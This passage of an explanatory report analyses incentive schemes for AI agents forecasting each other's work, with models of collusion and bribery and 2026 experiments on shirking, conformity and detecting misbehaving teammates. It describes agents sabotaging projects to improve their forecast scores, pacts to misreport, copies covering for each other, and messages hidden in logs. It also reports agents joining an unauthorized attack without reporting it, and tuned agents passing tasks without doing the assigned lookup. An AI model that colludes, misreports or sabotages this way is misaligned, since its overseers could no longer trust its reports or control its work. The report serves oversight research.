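The prize raised output by about one envelope when the supervisor decided the winner. When peers' ratings counted, output fell below the piece-rate level, and students credited each other with two envelopes fewer than the letter carrier did. Students also underreported each other's work by about one envelope in the first tournament, where doing so gained them nothing. That difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.09), but it suggests that some of the underreporting came from rivalry itself.

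Most students understated their rivals' output slightly, mainly when a rival had produced more than they had, so that they reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of three. Only nine of roughly 280 counts were zero, which is what a student who cared only about winning the second tournament would have reported for everybody else. Students were more willing to understate quality, which is partly a matter of opinion, and rated equally productive rivals about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did. A misreported probability may be similarly hard to detect, because a forecast of 0.69 can always pass for honest doubt.

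In the second tournament, only 60% of students expected their colleagues to report their output correctly. Once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the fall in output disappeared. They conclude that students worked less because they expected their colleagues to cheat them. But the researchers asked about expectations only after the work was over, so some students who had done little may have said they expected cheating as an excuse.

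Other experiments suggest what makes slander and sabotage more common. *Sabotage in Tournaments* found that a wider gap between winners' and losers' pay increased both effort and sabotage, and that people sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage". In Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, people who kept the same opponent chose sabotage less often than people whose opponents kept changing, although not every measure of sabotage was lower.

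### Making a forecast come true

B may also harm the project just to improve its own score, even if it has no rivalry with A. Suppose the overseer scores B's forecast of the joint outcome, and B has worked and knows that A has too. B's honest forecast is a 0.8 probability of success, which earns 0.84 on average. If B sabotages the project and forecasts certain failure, it earns 1. B would also earn 1 by guaranteeing success and forecasting it, but that is usually harder than causing failure.

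A multiplier of 733 made B willing to look when the overseer scored outcomes. At that multiplier, B gains 117 from sabotage. An equal share of the proceeds, worth 40 to B on average, would not be enough to prevent the sabotage.

A cross-forecast scored against an audit is safer, because breaking the project doesn't change whether A worked. B can still profit if it can stop A from working, for example by withholding a file that A needs. B's usual forecast of 0.9 earns 0.91 on average, and B would earn 1 if it knew the outcome for certain, so with the multiplier of 66, it gains about 6. B would gain as much by making sure that A worked, which the overseer would welcome.

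### Forecasters who compete

B's forecast can affect the project even if B can't intervene in it directly, because the overseer may act on the forecast. Suppose she has to give a task to A or C, and asks B how likely each is to succeed. The true chances are 50% for A and 25% for C. She picks the agent with the higher forecast and scores B's forecast for that agent.

If B is honest, the overseer picks A, and B's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If B claims that A has only a 20% chance of success, the overseer picks C, and B's expected score rises to 0.81 because C's result is easier to predict. The overseer never discovers the lie, because A never gets the task. The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the overseer always picks the option that looks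 best.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gets around this result by making several forecasters compete. Each one's payment is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. The overseer judges each option by the most favorable forecast that anyone gives it. Suppose a second forecaster, D, is honest:

| B's forecasts | The overseer picks | B's score | D's score | B's payment |
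|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 50%, C 25% | A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Runs down A: A 20%, C 25% | A | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Talks up C: A 50%, C 60% | C | 0.69 | 0.81 | −0.12 |

If B underrates A, the overseer's choice doesn't change, because D's forecast of 50% still stands. If B overrates C, the choice does change, but a more predictable task helps D's score as much as B's, and B's inaccuracy also lowers B's own score.

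Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer makes the choice she would make if she knew the truth, and every forecaster is honest about the option she chooses. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other options, though they may not be penalized for it. In a simple simulated environment, training models on this competitive objective made their forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation they had learned earlier.

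The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, but teammates who see different parts of the work rarely do. Suppose D knows nothing and forecasts 50% for both A and C, and the overseer averages B's and D's forecasts. (Hudson shows that averaging also works for two fully informed forecasters, under a mild condition on the overseer's preferences.) If B is honest, the overseer picks A and B's payment is 0. If B claims that A has a 20% chance, the overseer picks C. B then scores 0.81 and D scores 0.75, so B again gains by steering the overseer's choice.

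Competition also doesn't stop B from acting on the project directly, and can make sabotage more tempting. Suppose B breaks the project and forecasts failure, while D, unaware of the sabotage, forecasts a 0.8 chance of success. B scores 1 and D scores 0.36, so B is paid the difference, 0.64, compared with 0 for honesty. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the same sabotage gained B only 0.16. Joint scoring is therefore better suited to outside forecasters than to teammates, who can usually affect the result.

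### A pact to cover for each other

Agents can misreport to help each other as well as to hurt each other. Suppose A and B see each other's work perfectly, working costs each agent 20, and the overseer pays each agent 30 times the probability the other gives that it worked. If both work and report honestly, each earns 10 after the cost of working. If both shirk and report a probability of 1 for each other, each earns 30, and the overseer pays 60 for no work. B loses nothing by falsely reporting that A worked, since B's forecast doesn't affect its own pay. Scoring the forecasts by how well they agree would not help, because two agents who always forecast 1 agree perfectly.

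Now suppose the overseer audits some projects and scores the forecasts on those. Let S be the average reward for a perfect forecast, which is the multiplier times the share of projects she audits. Honest agents earn 10 + S each. Agents who shirk and forecast 1 still earn 30, because their forecasts score 0, so it may look as if S = 20 would be enough to make the pact unattractive. But they can do better with a more cautious lie. If both shirk and forecast x, each earns

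30x + S(1 − x²).

When S is at least 15, the best lie is to forecast x = 15/S, which earns S + 225/S. With S = 20, they forecast 0.75 and earn 31.25, slightly more than the 30 they would earn from honest work. No lie of this kind is profitable once S is at least 22.5. If she audits one project in ten, reaching that threshold requires a multiplier of 225.

A smaller reward can still break the pact by tempting each agent to betray the other. If S is 10, the pact earns each agent 30 and honest work earns 20. But if A has shirked and covers for B, B can earn 40 by forecasting 0 for A. Agents who meet only once would both forecast 0 for the other, and since each can foresee this, neither has a reason to shirk.

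Repeated contact, which helped A and B enforce effort on each other, can also help them enforce the pact to lie. If they expect to meet again, they can threaten to end the pact after a betrayal and go back to honest work. If B then betrays A, B gains 10 today but loses 10 on every later project. The pact holds if δ, again the weight of the next project relative to this one, is at least 1/2.

Planted lapses could replace the audits, but the pact still holds if A tells B which projects have them, because B can then forecast 0 on those projects and 1 on all the others.

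She could also ask an outside forecaster, C, who sees the same work and has no part in the pact. If she averages B's forecast of 1 with C's forecast of 0, A still gets 15, which is more than the 10 it would earn by working. If she uses the lower of the two, A gets nothing and the pact fails. But using the lower forecast also lets C leave A with nothing by making a single false forecast, and it gives A and B a reason to recruit C. They would gain 40 between them from C's cooperation, so to keep C from joining them, C has to expect to lose more than 40 by lying.

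### Outbidding the bribe

Economists have studied such side deals since a 1986 article by Jean Tirole. In his model, a supervisor stands between a principal and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the worker, which he can hide but can't forge, and the worker may pay him to hide it. Tirole argued that the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts, under which no such deal is worth making. In the simplest case, she pays the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

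Suppose B always obtains proof if A shirks. If B hands it over, A loses L in pay and B gains a reward R. Side payments may be hard to make, so suppose that for each 1 that one agent gives up, the other receives only k. The overseer then has to prevent two deals:

- A could pay B to hide the proof. To prevent this, R must be at least kL.
- A could shirk on purpose so that B can collect the reward and share it. A loses L but saves 20 in effort, so to prevent this, kR must be no more than L − 20.

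Both conditions can hold only if

L ≥ 20/(1 − k²).

Without side payments, a penalty of 20 is enough to make A work. If half of each side payment is lost, the penalty has to be 26.7, and if a tenth is lost, it has to be 105. If nothing is lost, no combination of penalty and reward is enough. A and B then act as a single agent, and the overseer has to tie their total pay to something they can't agree to misreport, such as an audit or the project's outcome.

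Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort extended this work to agents who also hide things from each other. If A doesn't know how much B would gain from a deal, they may fail to agree on its terms, and the overseer can take advantage of that. In a 2000 article, they considered agents whose private information is correlated. Crémer and McLean had shown that the overseer can fully exploit even a weak correlation if the agents don't collude. Laffont and Martimort found that if the agents do collude, she has to accept some inefficiency, and a weak correlation helps her only a little. This creates a difficulty for peer monitoring, because agents who can see each other's work better can tell the overseer more but may also find it easier to agree on a deal.

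### Would people keep the pact?

Towry (2002), in *Control in a Teamwork Environment*, tested a pact of this kind with 128 graduate business students. Under one pay scheme, two students each chose high or low effort, saw the other's choice and reported it to management. High effort cost 10 points. Students who worked and told the truth earned 10 points each. If both shirked, their earnings depended on what they reported:

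| | B covers for A | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| A covers for B | A 20, B 20 | A 0, B 30 |
| A exposes B | A 30, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

Each student earns 10 more by exposing the other, whatever the other reports. Standard theory therefore predicts that neither will trust the pact and that both will work.

Towry also varied how much the students felt like a team. She randomly assigned them to color groups, then paired some within their group and others across groups. The instructions called a partner from the same group "your teammate" and one from the other group "the other person". Each pair played 20 rounds and could exchange written notes.

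Students chose high effort 57% of the time when paired across groups, but only 33% of the time when paired within a group. This difference is statistically significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. Students paired across groups exposed about a third of the low choices they saw. Despite the lower effort within groups, 87% of the reports there were favorable, and they did not depend significantly on whether the partner had worked.

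In another scheme, pay depended on the pair's joint output, and students made no reports but could punish a partner who had shirked. Here the same team feeling increased effort. Taylor (2004), summarizing Towry (2003), notes that this may explain why firms more often let teams police themselves than pay people according to peer reports.

Pairs who reported to management worked less if they had exchanged notes. The notes may have helped them collude, but the pairs chose whether to write, so those who already wanted to collude may have written more.

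The reporting scheme also rewarded true accusations and penalized false ones, but it did not penalize false favorable reports. An overseer could audit some favorable reports and penalize those that were false. The students had already given up 10 points each time they covered for a shirker, though, so a small penalty might not change much.

### Copies, contact and channels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of actors who meet repeatedly, observe each other and can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. A team set up for peer monitoring meets several of these conditions by design.

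Copies of one model may cover for each other without an agreement. In the pact with S = 10, B gains 10 by betraying A, as long as A's choice doesn't depend on B's. But if B expects A, its copy, to decide exactly as it does, it compares 30 each if both keep the pact with 10 each if both betray. B will then cover for A, even if they exchange no messages and B doesn't expect them to meet again. Whether AI agents reason this way is an empirical question.

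The same reasoning weakens Hudson's competition. Two copies are more likely to have the same knowledge, as the theorem requires, but if they also tell the same lie, their scores cancel out and neither is penalized.

Idowu and colleagues propose adapting leniency programs, which competition authorities use to break up cartels. The first agent to report a pact would escape punishment and keep its reward, and later reports would earn less. They also suggest adding agents whose only job is to report collusion. Leniency depends on each agent fearing that another will report first, so it may work poorly among copies of the same model that expect each other to stay silent. Using different models could make the threat of being reported more credible.

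Penalties may help too. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs learned to collude. When the researchers penalized prices above the market average, collusion fell toward zero as the penalty increased. They needed only public prices to apply that penalty, whereas an overseer has to find out what the teammate did before punishing a false forecast. Developers can also copy or slightly modify an agent, so it isn't clear when a sanction should carry over to the new version. Penalties that are too broad may lead agents to avoid useful cooperation.

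The overseer can limit repeated contact by rotating agents between teams or preventing them from remembering who betrayed whom. But in Vandegrift and Yavas's experiment, people with a fixed opponent chose sabotage less often, so rotation might reduce collusion but lead to more false accusations. This risk is smaller if she doesn't make teammates compete for pay.

B must see A's work to monitor it, but the two don't need to talk. The overseer can let B read A's logs without giving them a message channel, and have B submit its forecast privately. Sealed bids similarly make cartels less stable, because a member can undercut the others without their noticing at once. But if A's reward depends only on B's forecast, A can infer that forecast from the reward. Basing the reward on several forecasts combined hides B's better. A could still leave B a message in the log, and Idowu and colleagues cite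 research in which language models hid messages in ordinary text.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) offers some evidence of how AI agents treat each other's misconduct when nobody asks them about it. It examined a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing joined an unauthorized attack on another company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the activity outside the group, and none that tried. Many agents recognized that the activity was out of bounds, but this rarely limited what they did. The report describes one agent that decided not to take part.

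These counts don't show how often AI agents in general would stay silent. Nearly all the transcripts came from one research model, and OpenAI selected them mostly by searching for agents that had used the group's message board. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warn that these readers made mistakes and may have judged the agents in the transcripts too charitably.

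According to that AI analysis, the few agents that considered reporting held back mainly because they thought it wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. An overseer who asks for cross-forecasts removes both obstacles, because she makes reporting part of the task and gives agents a way to do it. She still has to give them a reason to answer truthfully, because an agent that wants to protect its peers can forecast that they worked.

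## Do AI agents shirk, and can they tell when others do?

Rewarding an agent for working, or for reporting honestly on a teammate, makes sense only if the agent responds to rewards. In experiments published in 2026, some AI models followed their own payoffs almost exactly, while others helped a teammate even when it lowered their own payoff. Researchers have also tested how well models predict each other's behavior, and whether a team of agents can identify the member causing trouble.

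### Paying to warn a teammate

Malenfant turned Holmström's model into a game for language models. Each of two agents has a list of options with known values, one of which is unsafe. Only the agent's partner can find out which one. For example, an agent's options might be worth 13, 8, 6 and 2. If the first is unsafe, the agent should choose the second, but it can't know the first is unsafe unless its partner warns it.

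The game has three steps:

1. Each agent either answers an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or gives up that reward and pays 0.10 to look up which of its partner's options is unsafe.
2. An agent that looked can post a warning.
3. Each agent picks one of its own options. It earns 0.15 for picking the best safe one, and if both agents do so, each earns another 0.50.

Looking corresponds to working, and taking the easy reward corresponds to shirking. If agents pass on accurate warnings, and an agent without a warning chooses wrongly, an agent can expect these payoffs:

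| | Its partner looks | Its partner takes the easy reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| The agent takes the easy reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both look, but an agent that looks alone loses 0.10. Looking is worthwhile only if an agent is more than 90% sure its partner will look too. As in Halac and colleagues' model, both may shirk simply because each expects the other to.

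To remove this uncertainty, Malenfant ran a second version in which the partner followed a script and always did its part. The team then succeeded if the agent looked and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 to the two agents together. Malenfant varied the agent's share of this reward, α, and the cost of looking, k. Since looking also meant giving up the easy 0.35, it paid only if

α > 0.35 + k.

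At a cost of 0.10, a self-interested agent should look if it gets more than 45% of the team's reward. With a smaller share, Holmström's problem arises because looking produces 1 for the team, but the agent's share of that is less than the 0.45 that looking costs.

### Who helps at a loss?

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share, with 45 decisions for each combination. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. They looked in these percentages of decisions:

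| Model | All decisions where looking meant a loss | Loss of 0.05 | No gain or loss | Gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Malenfant could estimate the share at which three of the models switched from shirking to looking. Averaged over nine costs, the switching point differed from the prediction by 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. At a cost of 0.10, the predicted share is 0.45, and Sol switched at 0.438, Nemotron at 0.474 and Opus at 0.421. Muse and Fable looked more than half the time at every combination, so they had no switching point.

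Opus behaved oddly despite its small error. It looked in 15% of the decisions where looking lowered its payoff by 0.05, but in 59% of those where looking lowered it more. Opus was therefore least willing to help when it had the least to lose by helping, whereas an agent that weighed its own payoff against its partner's safety would do the opposite.

Misunderstanding can't explain the differences, because every model answered at least 99.7% of separate questions about the payoffs correctly. In one explanation, Fable noted that it would earn 0.05 more by not looking, then wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Such explanations can be unreliable, but this one fits what Fable did.

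In this setting, an overseer could treat Sol and Nemotron much like the agents in economic models and get them to work by raising their share above the threshold. The same increase would be wasted on Fable, which would have worked anyway.

However, Malenfant's prompt showed the agent its payoff from each choice and made that payoff its objective. Sol and Nemotron were therefore following instructions when they shirked, unlike an employee who shirks against the employer's wishes. The test shows that these models can respond precisely to an incentive, but not that they avoid work when nobody mentions one. The prompt also asked for a check on safety or formatting in each explanation, which may have encouraged Fable and Muse to put safety first.

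### When the partner is a copy

In the full game, nobody scripts the partner, and both agents run on the same model. The models behaved quite differently there. This table shows how often three of them looked:

| Cost of looking | Sol | Opus | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0% |

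When looking costs more than 0.15, an agent earns more by taking the easy reward, whatever its partner does. Sol still looked 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, although it never gave up even 0.05 when its partner followed a script. Two agents that both look earn more than two that both shirk as long as the cost is below 0.30, and Sol stopped looking only when the cost was above 0.30.

We would expect this from copies that each assume the other will decide as they do, and that kind of reasoning could also lead copies to cover for each other. We would also expect it from agents that simply try to maximize the team's score, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

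Fable, the most generous model with a scripted partner, was the least willing to look here. This may have been reasonable, because looking only helps if both agents look, share what they learn and use it. Fable's teams failed at every cost, and at a cost of 0.10 only about half of its responses were in a valid format. Whatever the reason, an overseer who used Fable's behavior in one version of the game to predict its behavior in the other would have been badly wrong.

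Team size affected some models more than others. At a cost of 0.10, Opus looked 90% of the time in teams of two, 38% in teams of five and 15% in teams of ten. The team bonus requires every agent to choose correctly, so in a team of ten, looking is worthwhile only if the agent is about 98.8% sure of each of the other nine. Even a small doubt about them could therefore explain the drop, though it also resembles social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort as their group grows.

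Sol still looked 96% of the time in teams of ten, but those teams succeeded only 69% of the time. If ten agents each look 96% of the time, independently of one another, all ten will look 66% of the time, so occasional lapses are enough to explain the failures. An overseer who saw nearly a third of these projects fail might wrongly suspect that shirking was widespread.

Some smaller models failed without shirking. Gemma-2-2B paid to look 78% of the time, but the information led to a correct choice in only 9% of the cases where it could have, and its teams never succeeded. Mistral NeMo 12B produced valid responses only 7% of the time. An overseer who saw only the joint outcome could not have distinguished either model from one that had chosen the easy reward.

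### Perfect results without the work

A team can also succeed when nobody does the assigned work. In the standard version of the game, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, although no prompt mentioned this. Malenfant used GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, on Muse. The new instructions were to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next one. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it looked fell from 51% to 0.3%.

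Malenfant then changed how an option's value related to its safety. When value no longer indicated whether an option was safe, Muse's success rate with the rewritten instructions fell to 12.5%, compared with 89% without them. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, the rate fell to zero, compared with 100% without them.

GEPA produced three sets of instructions for Opus, and the agents got perfect results in the standard game with all three. They always looked with one set and almost never with the other two. Until the pattern changed, an overseer could have detected this difference only by learning which agents looked, because the results were the same. Skipping the lookup did no harm while the pattern held, so she would also have to decide whether to count it as shirking.

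Malenfant's method, CREDIT, corrects this by training on sets of games that look identical to the agents but hide different hazards. It gives credit for looking only if looking leads to a better result than the best alternative in every game of the set. After this training, Muse always looked and always succeeded, whichever pattern the game followed. The method requires the trainer to know where the hazards are, which she does because she put them there, as with planted lapses.

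### Loafing or conformity?

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, set out to measure loafing directly. They asked three models to find an identification code by linking three facts in a long system log. The prompt always included a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. In most conditions, it also told the model that a team of named AI auditors would review its answer. If it described at least two auditors, it added that they had already agreed on the wrong code. The auditors existed only as descriptions in the prompt.

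Shehata and Li placed the task in three kinds of background text, taken from software issues, general assistant tasks and conversations. GPT-5.4 gave these proportions of correct answers:

| What the prompt said about auditors | Software issues | Assistant tasks | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| One auditor, no stated opinion | 97% | 96% | 25% |
| Two auditors, agreed on the wrong code | 23% | 43% | 9% |
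| Three, agreed on the wrong code | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Five, agreed on the wrong code | 37% | 53% | 8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was less affected, and its accuracy never fell below 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong code, no matter how many auditors the prompt mentioned.

Conformity explains most of the drop better than loafing, which is Shehata and Li's interpretation. A loafing agent should put in less effort as soon as it hears that somebody will check its answer, but mentioning a single auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text type. The large drops came when the prompt claimed that auditors agreed on the wrong code. Loafing should also get worse as the group grows, yet GPT-5.4 did better with five auditors than with two on both software issues and assistant tasks.

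GPT-5.4's written reasoning also suggests that it often did the work. Another model rated how many of the three necessary facts GPT-5.4 cited, from 1 for none to 5 for all. On software issues with two auditors, the average rating was 3.4, although only 23% of the answers were correct. Even if every correct answer scored 5, the incorrect ones averaged about 2.9, so GPT-5.4 often cited some of the right evidence but still answered incorrectly. On assistant tasks, it cited almost nothing even where all its answers were right, so a lack of visible reasoning isn't evidence that it skipped the work.

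The best evidence for loafing comes from one exception, GPT-5.4 with conversations as background. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned a single auditor that had expressed no opinion. It adopted the wrong code in only 7% of these cases, so most of its errors must have had another cause. It may have left the work to the auditor, but the drop occurred with only one model and one kind of text.

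If agents make cross-forecasts one after another and see the earlier ones, a model like GPT-5.4 might conform to a false consensus about A even after finding evidence against it. The overseer can avoid this by collecting the forecasts privately.

### How well do models predict models?

If B can't see A's work on the current project, its forecast depends on how well it can predict A's behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such predictions, starting with models' predictions of their own behavior. It measured how 12 models behaved on nine tests, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of several school and university subjects. A good predictor would identify the subjects in which the model gives in most often.

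They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a bare description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
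| An outside model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Because the measured rates contain some noise, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. The model's answers about itself, when it was given the exact questions, reached roughly a quarter of the highest possible correlation, while using the average behavior of other models as the predictor reached about 70%.

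Records improved predictions, but a model had no advantage in reading its own. Given the same record, the outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the model's behavior better than the model itself did. Models also did no better at predicting themselves from their own records than at predicting another model from that model's record. This is encouraging for peer monitoring because it suggests that B could learn as much from A's record as A could.

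The rest of the table shows that models predicted their own behavior about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with the behavior of every model, the correlation was 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with that of others. Most of the apparent self-knowledge was general knowledge of how AI models behave. Larger models were no better at identifying how their own behavior differed from that of other models.

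B could therefore forecast A's behavior fairly accurately without knowing anything about A in particular. So the overseer's benchmark for B's forecasts should include both A's usual behavior and what B would forecast for a typical AI agent on the same project.

General knowledge about models is most useful where models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliably measurable variation in behavior is specific to one model. This share was about 4% on a test of factual ability, because the same subjects are hard for different models. In two tests of whether agents follow a policy during longer tasks, it was as high as 97%. The correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of other models was −0.09 in one of these tests and 0.38 in the other.

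Models may differ in how much they shirk. In Malenfant's game with a scripted partner, Sol helped at a loss 0% of the time and Fable 98%. An overseer who predicted each model's rate from the average of the other four would have expected 54% for Sol and 29% for Fable.

Models also gave flattering estimates of their own behavior. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behavior, their estimates for themselves from a bare description averaged 0.15 lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. An agent's assurance that it would not shirk is therefore weak evidence. The study doesn't show whether a model is equally generous toward a teammate that is its copy.

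Earlier research had reported stronger evidence of self-knowledge. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses. The models did this better than other models trained on examples of the same responses, and the researchers took this as evidence of introspection. Blandfort and Pawar consider the comparison too weak because the other models learned from a limited number of examples. The two studies also differ in that Binder and colleagues tested predictions of single responses rather than of general tendencies.

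Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, and the models learned to predict it. But the training also changed their behavior, so the predictions partly described how they used to behave. The improvement also did not carry over broadly to other tests. An overseer who trained a whole team to forecast one another might have the same difficulty, because every agent would be learning about teammates that were changing too.

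### Finding the culprit in a kitchen

In the cooking game mentioned earlier, Heo and colleagues tested whether agents could identify a misbehaving teammate while working. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to make as many soups as possible. Two fetched ingredients, a third chopped them, and the fourth cooked and served. All of them could see the kitchen, the chat and everyone's recent actions. In three of the four conditions, one of the two agents fetching ingredients had secret instructions to misbehave, which it followed in about 30% of the relevant steps.

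| What the misbehaving agent did | Teammates named it | A teammate named it and described the problem in one message | Step at which a teammate first mentioned a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised one task and did another | 90% | 61% | 47 |
| Took over teammates' tasks | 88% | 54% | 42 |
| Left ingredients in inconvenient places | 97% | 31% | 77 |

The middle columns show percentages of games, which could last up to 250 steps each. The first type of misbehavior is closest to shirking, because the agent claims to do a job and then doesn't. Teammates could notice it by comparing the agent's latest message with its next action. To explain misplaced ingredients, they had to connect a shortage with something that happened several steps earlier.

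Guessing could produce rates similar to those in the second column. When the software detected a possible breakdown, it prompted an agent to speak, and the agent had to address a teammate by name. If an honest agent picks one of its three teammates at random, it names the culprit a third of the time. After six such messages, the chance that at least one named the culprit is 91%. To interpret a hit rate of 90%, an overseer would need to know how often agents named honest teammates in the same way.

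Agents are less likely to name the culprit and describe the problem in the same message by luck, and doing so was also more closely related to whether the team recovered. When an agent left ingredients in the wrong places, its teammates named it in nearly every game, but in 64 of 90 games they made the same request at least twice without adding any new information about the kitchen. Production hardly recovered after they noticed the problem.

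The misbehaving agent's position also affected how soon teammates identified it. In a small follow-up with 15 games per position, Heo and colleagues gave the secret instructions to each of the four agents in turn. When one of the two agents fetching ingredients was misplacing things, teammates took 72 to 77 steps to identify it. They took 138 steps to identify the agent that chopped and 118 to identify the one that cooked. The researchers had predicted this delay because the chopper and the cook were supposed to help with fetching early in the game, when teammates would tend to blame the fetchers for problems.

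Agents often responded to the broken promises by taking over the work themselves. In that condition, 48% of the messages that tried to correct the problem were about what the speaker would do, rather than what the culprit should do. This helped the team recover, but it would also make the misbehavior harder to detect for an overseer who looked only at the number of soups, since the team still made nearly as many as usual.

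Telling agents to identify who was causing a breakdown cut production in teams without a culprit, as mentioned earlier, but it helped against two of the three kinds of misbehavior:

| Misbehavior in the team | Soups without the instruction | Soups with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Broken promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Taking over others' tasks | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

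The instruction raised production by 2.1 soups when an agent misplaced ingredients and lowered it by 3.0 when no agent misbehaved. If these were the only two possibilities, the instruction would raise average production only if more than 59% of teams contained an agent that misplaced ingredients. If A and B each work 90% of the time, as in the earlier examples, somebody shirks on only 19% of projects, so a general instruction to look for culprits would probably do more harm than good.

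According to the chat logs, agents with this instruction treated ordinary variation in the work as a teammate's failure. Each accusation also interrupted both the agent making it and the agent answering it. An overseer could avoid these interruptions by asking agents for private forecasts after the work is done, but the agents might still mistake ordinary variation for shirking.

The kitchen agents had to say something when the work stalled, whereas real teammates can stay silent, as the agents in the July 2026 incident almost always did. But the kitchen agents didn't state how confident they were, and they weren't rewarded for being right. The experiment therefore shows how well agents can identify a culprit when the software prompts them, but not whether scoring their forecasts would make them look more carefully or accuse fewer honest teammates.
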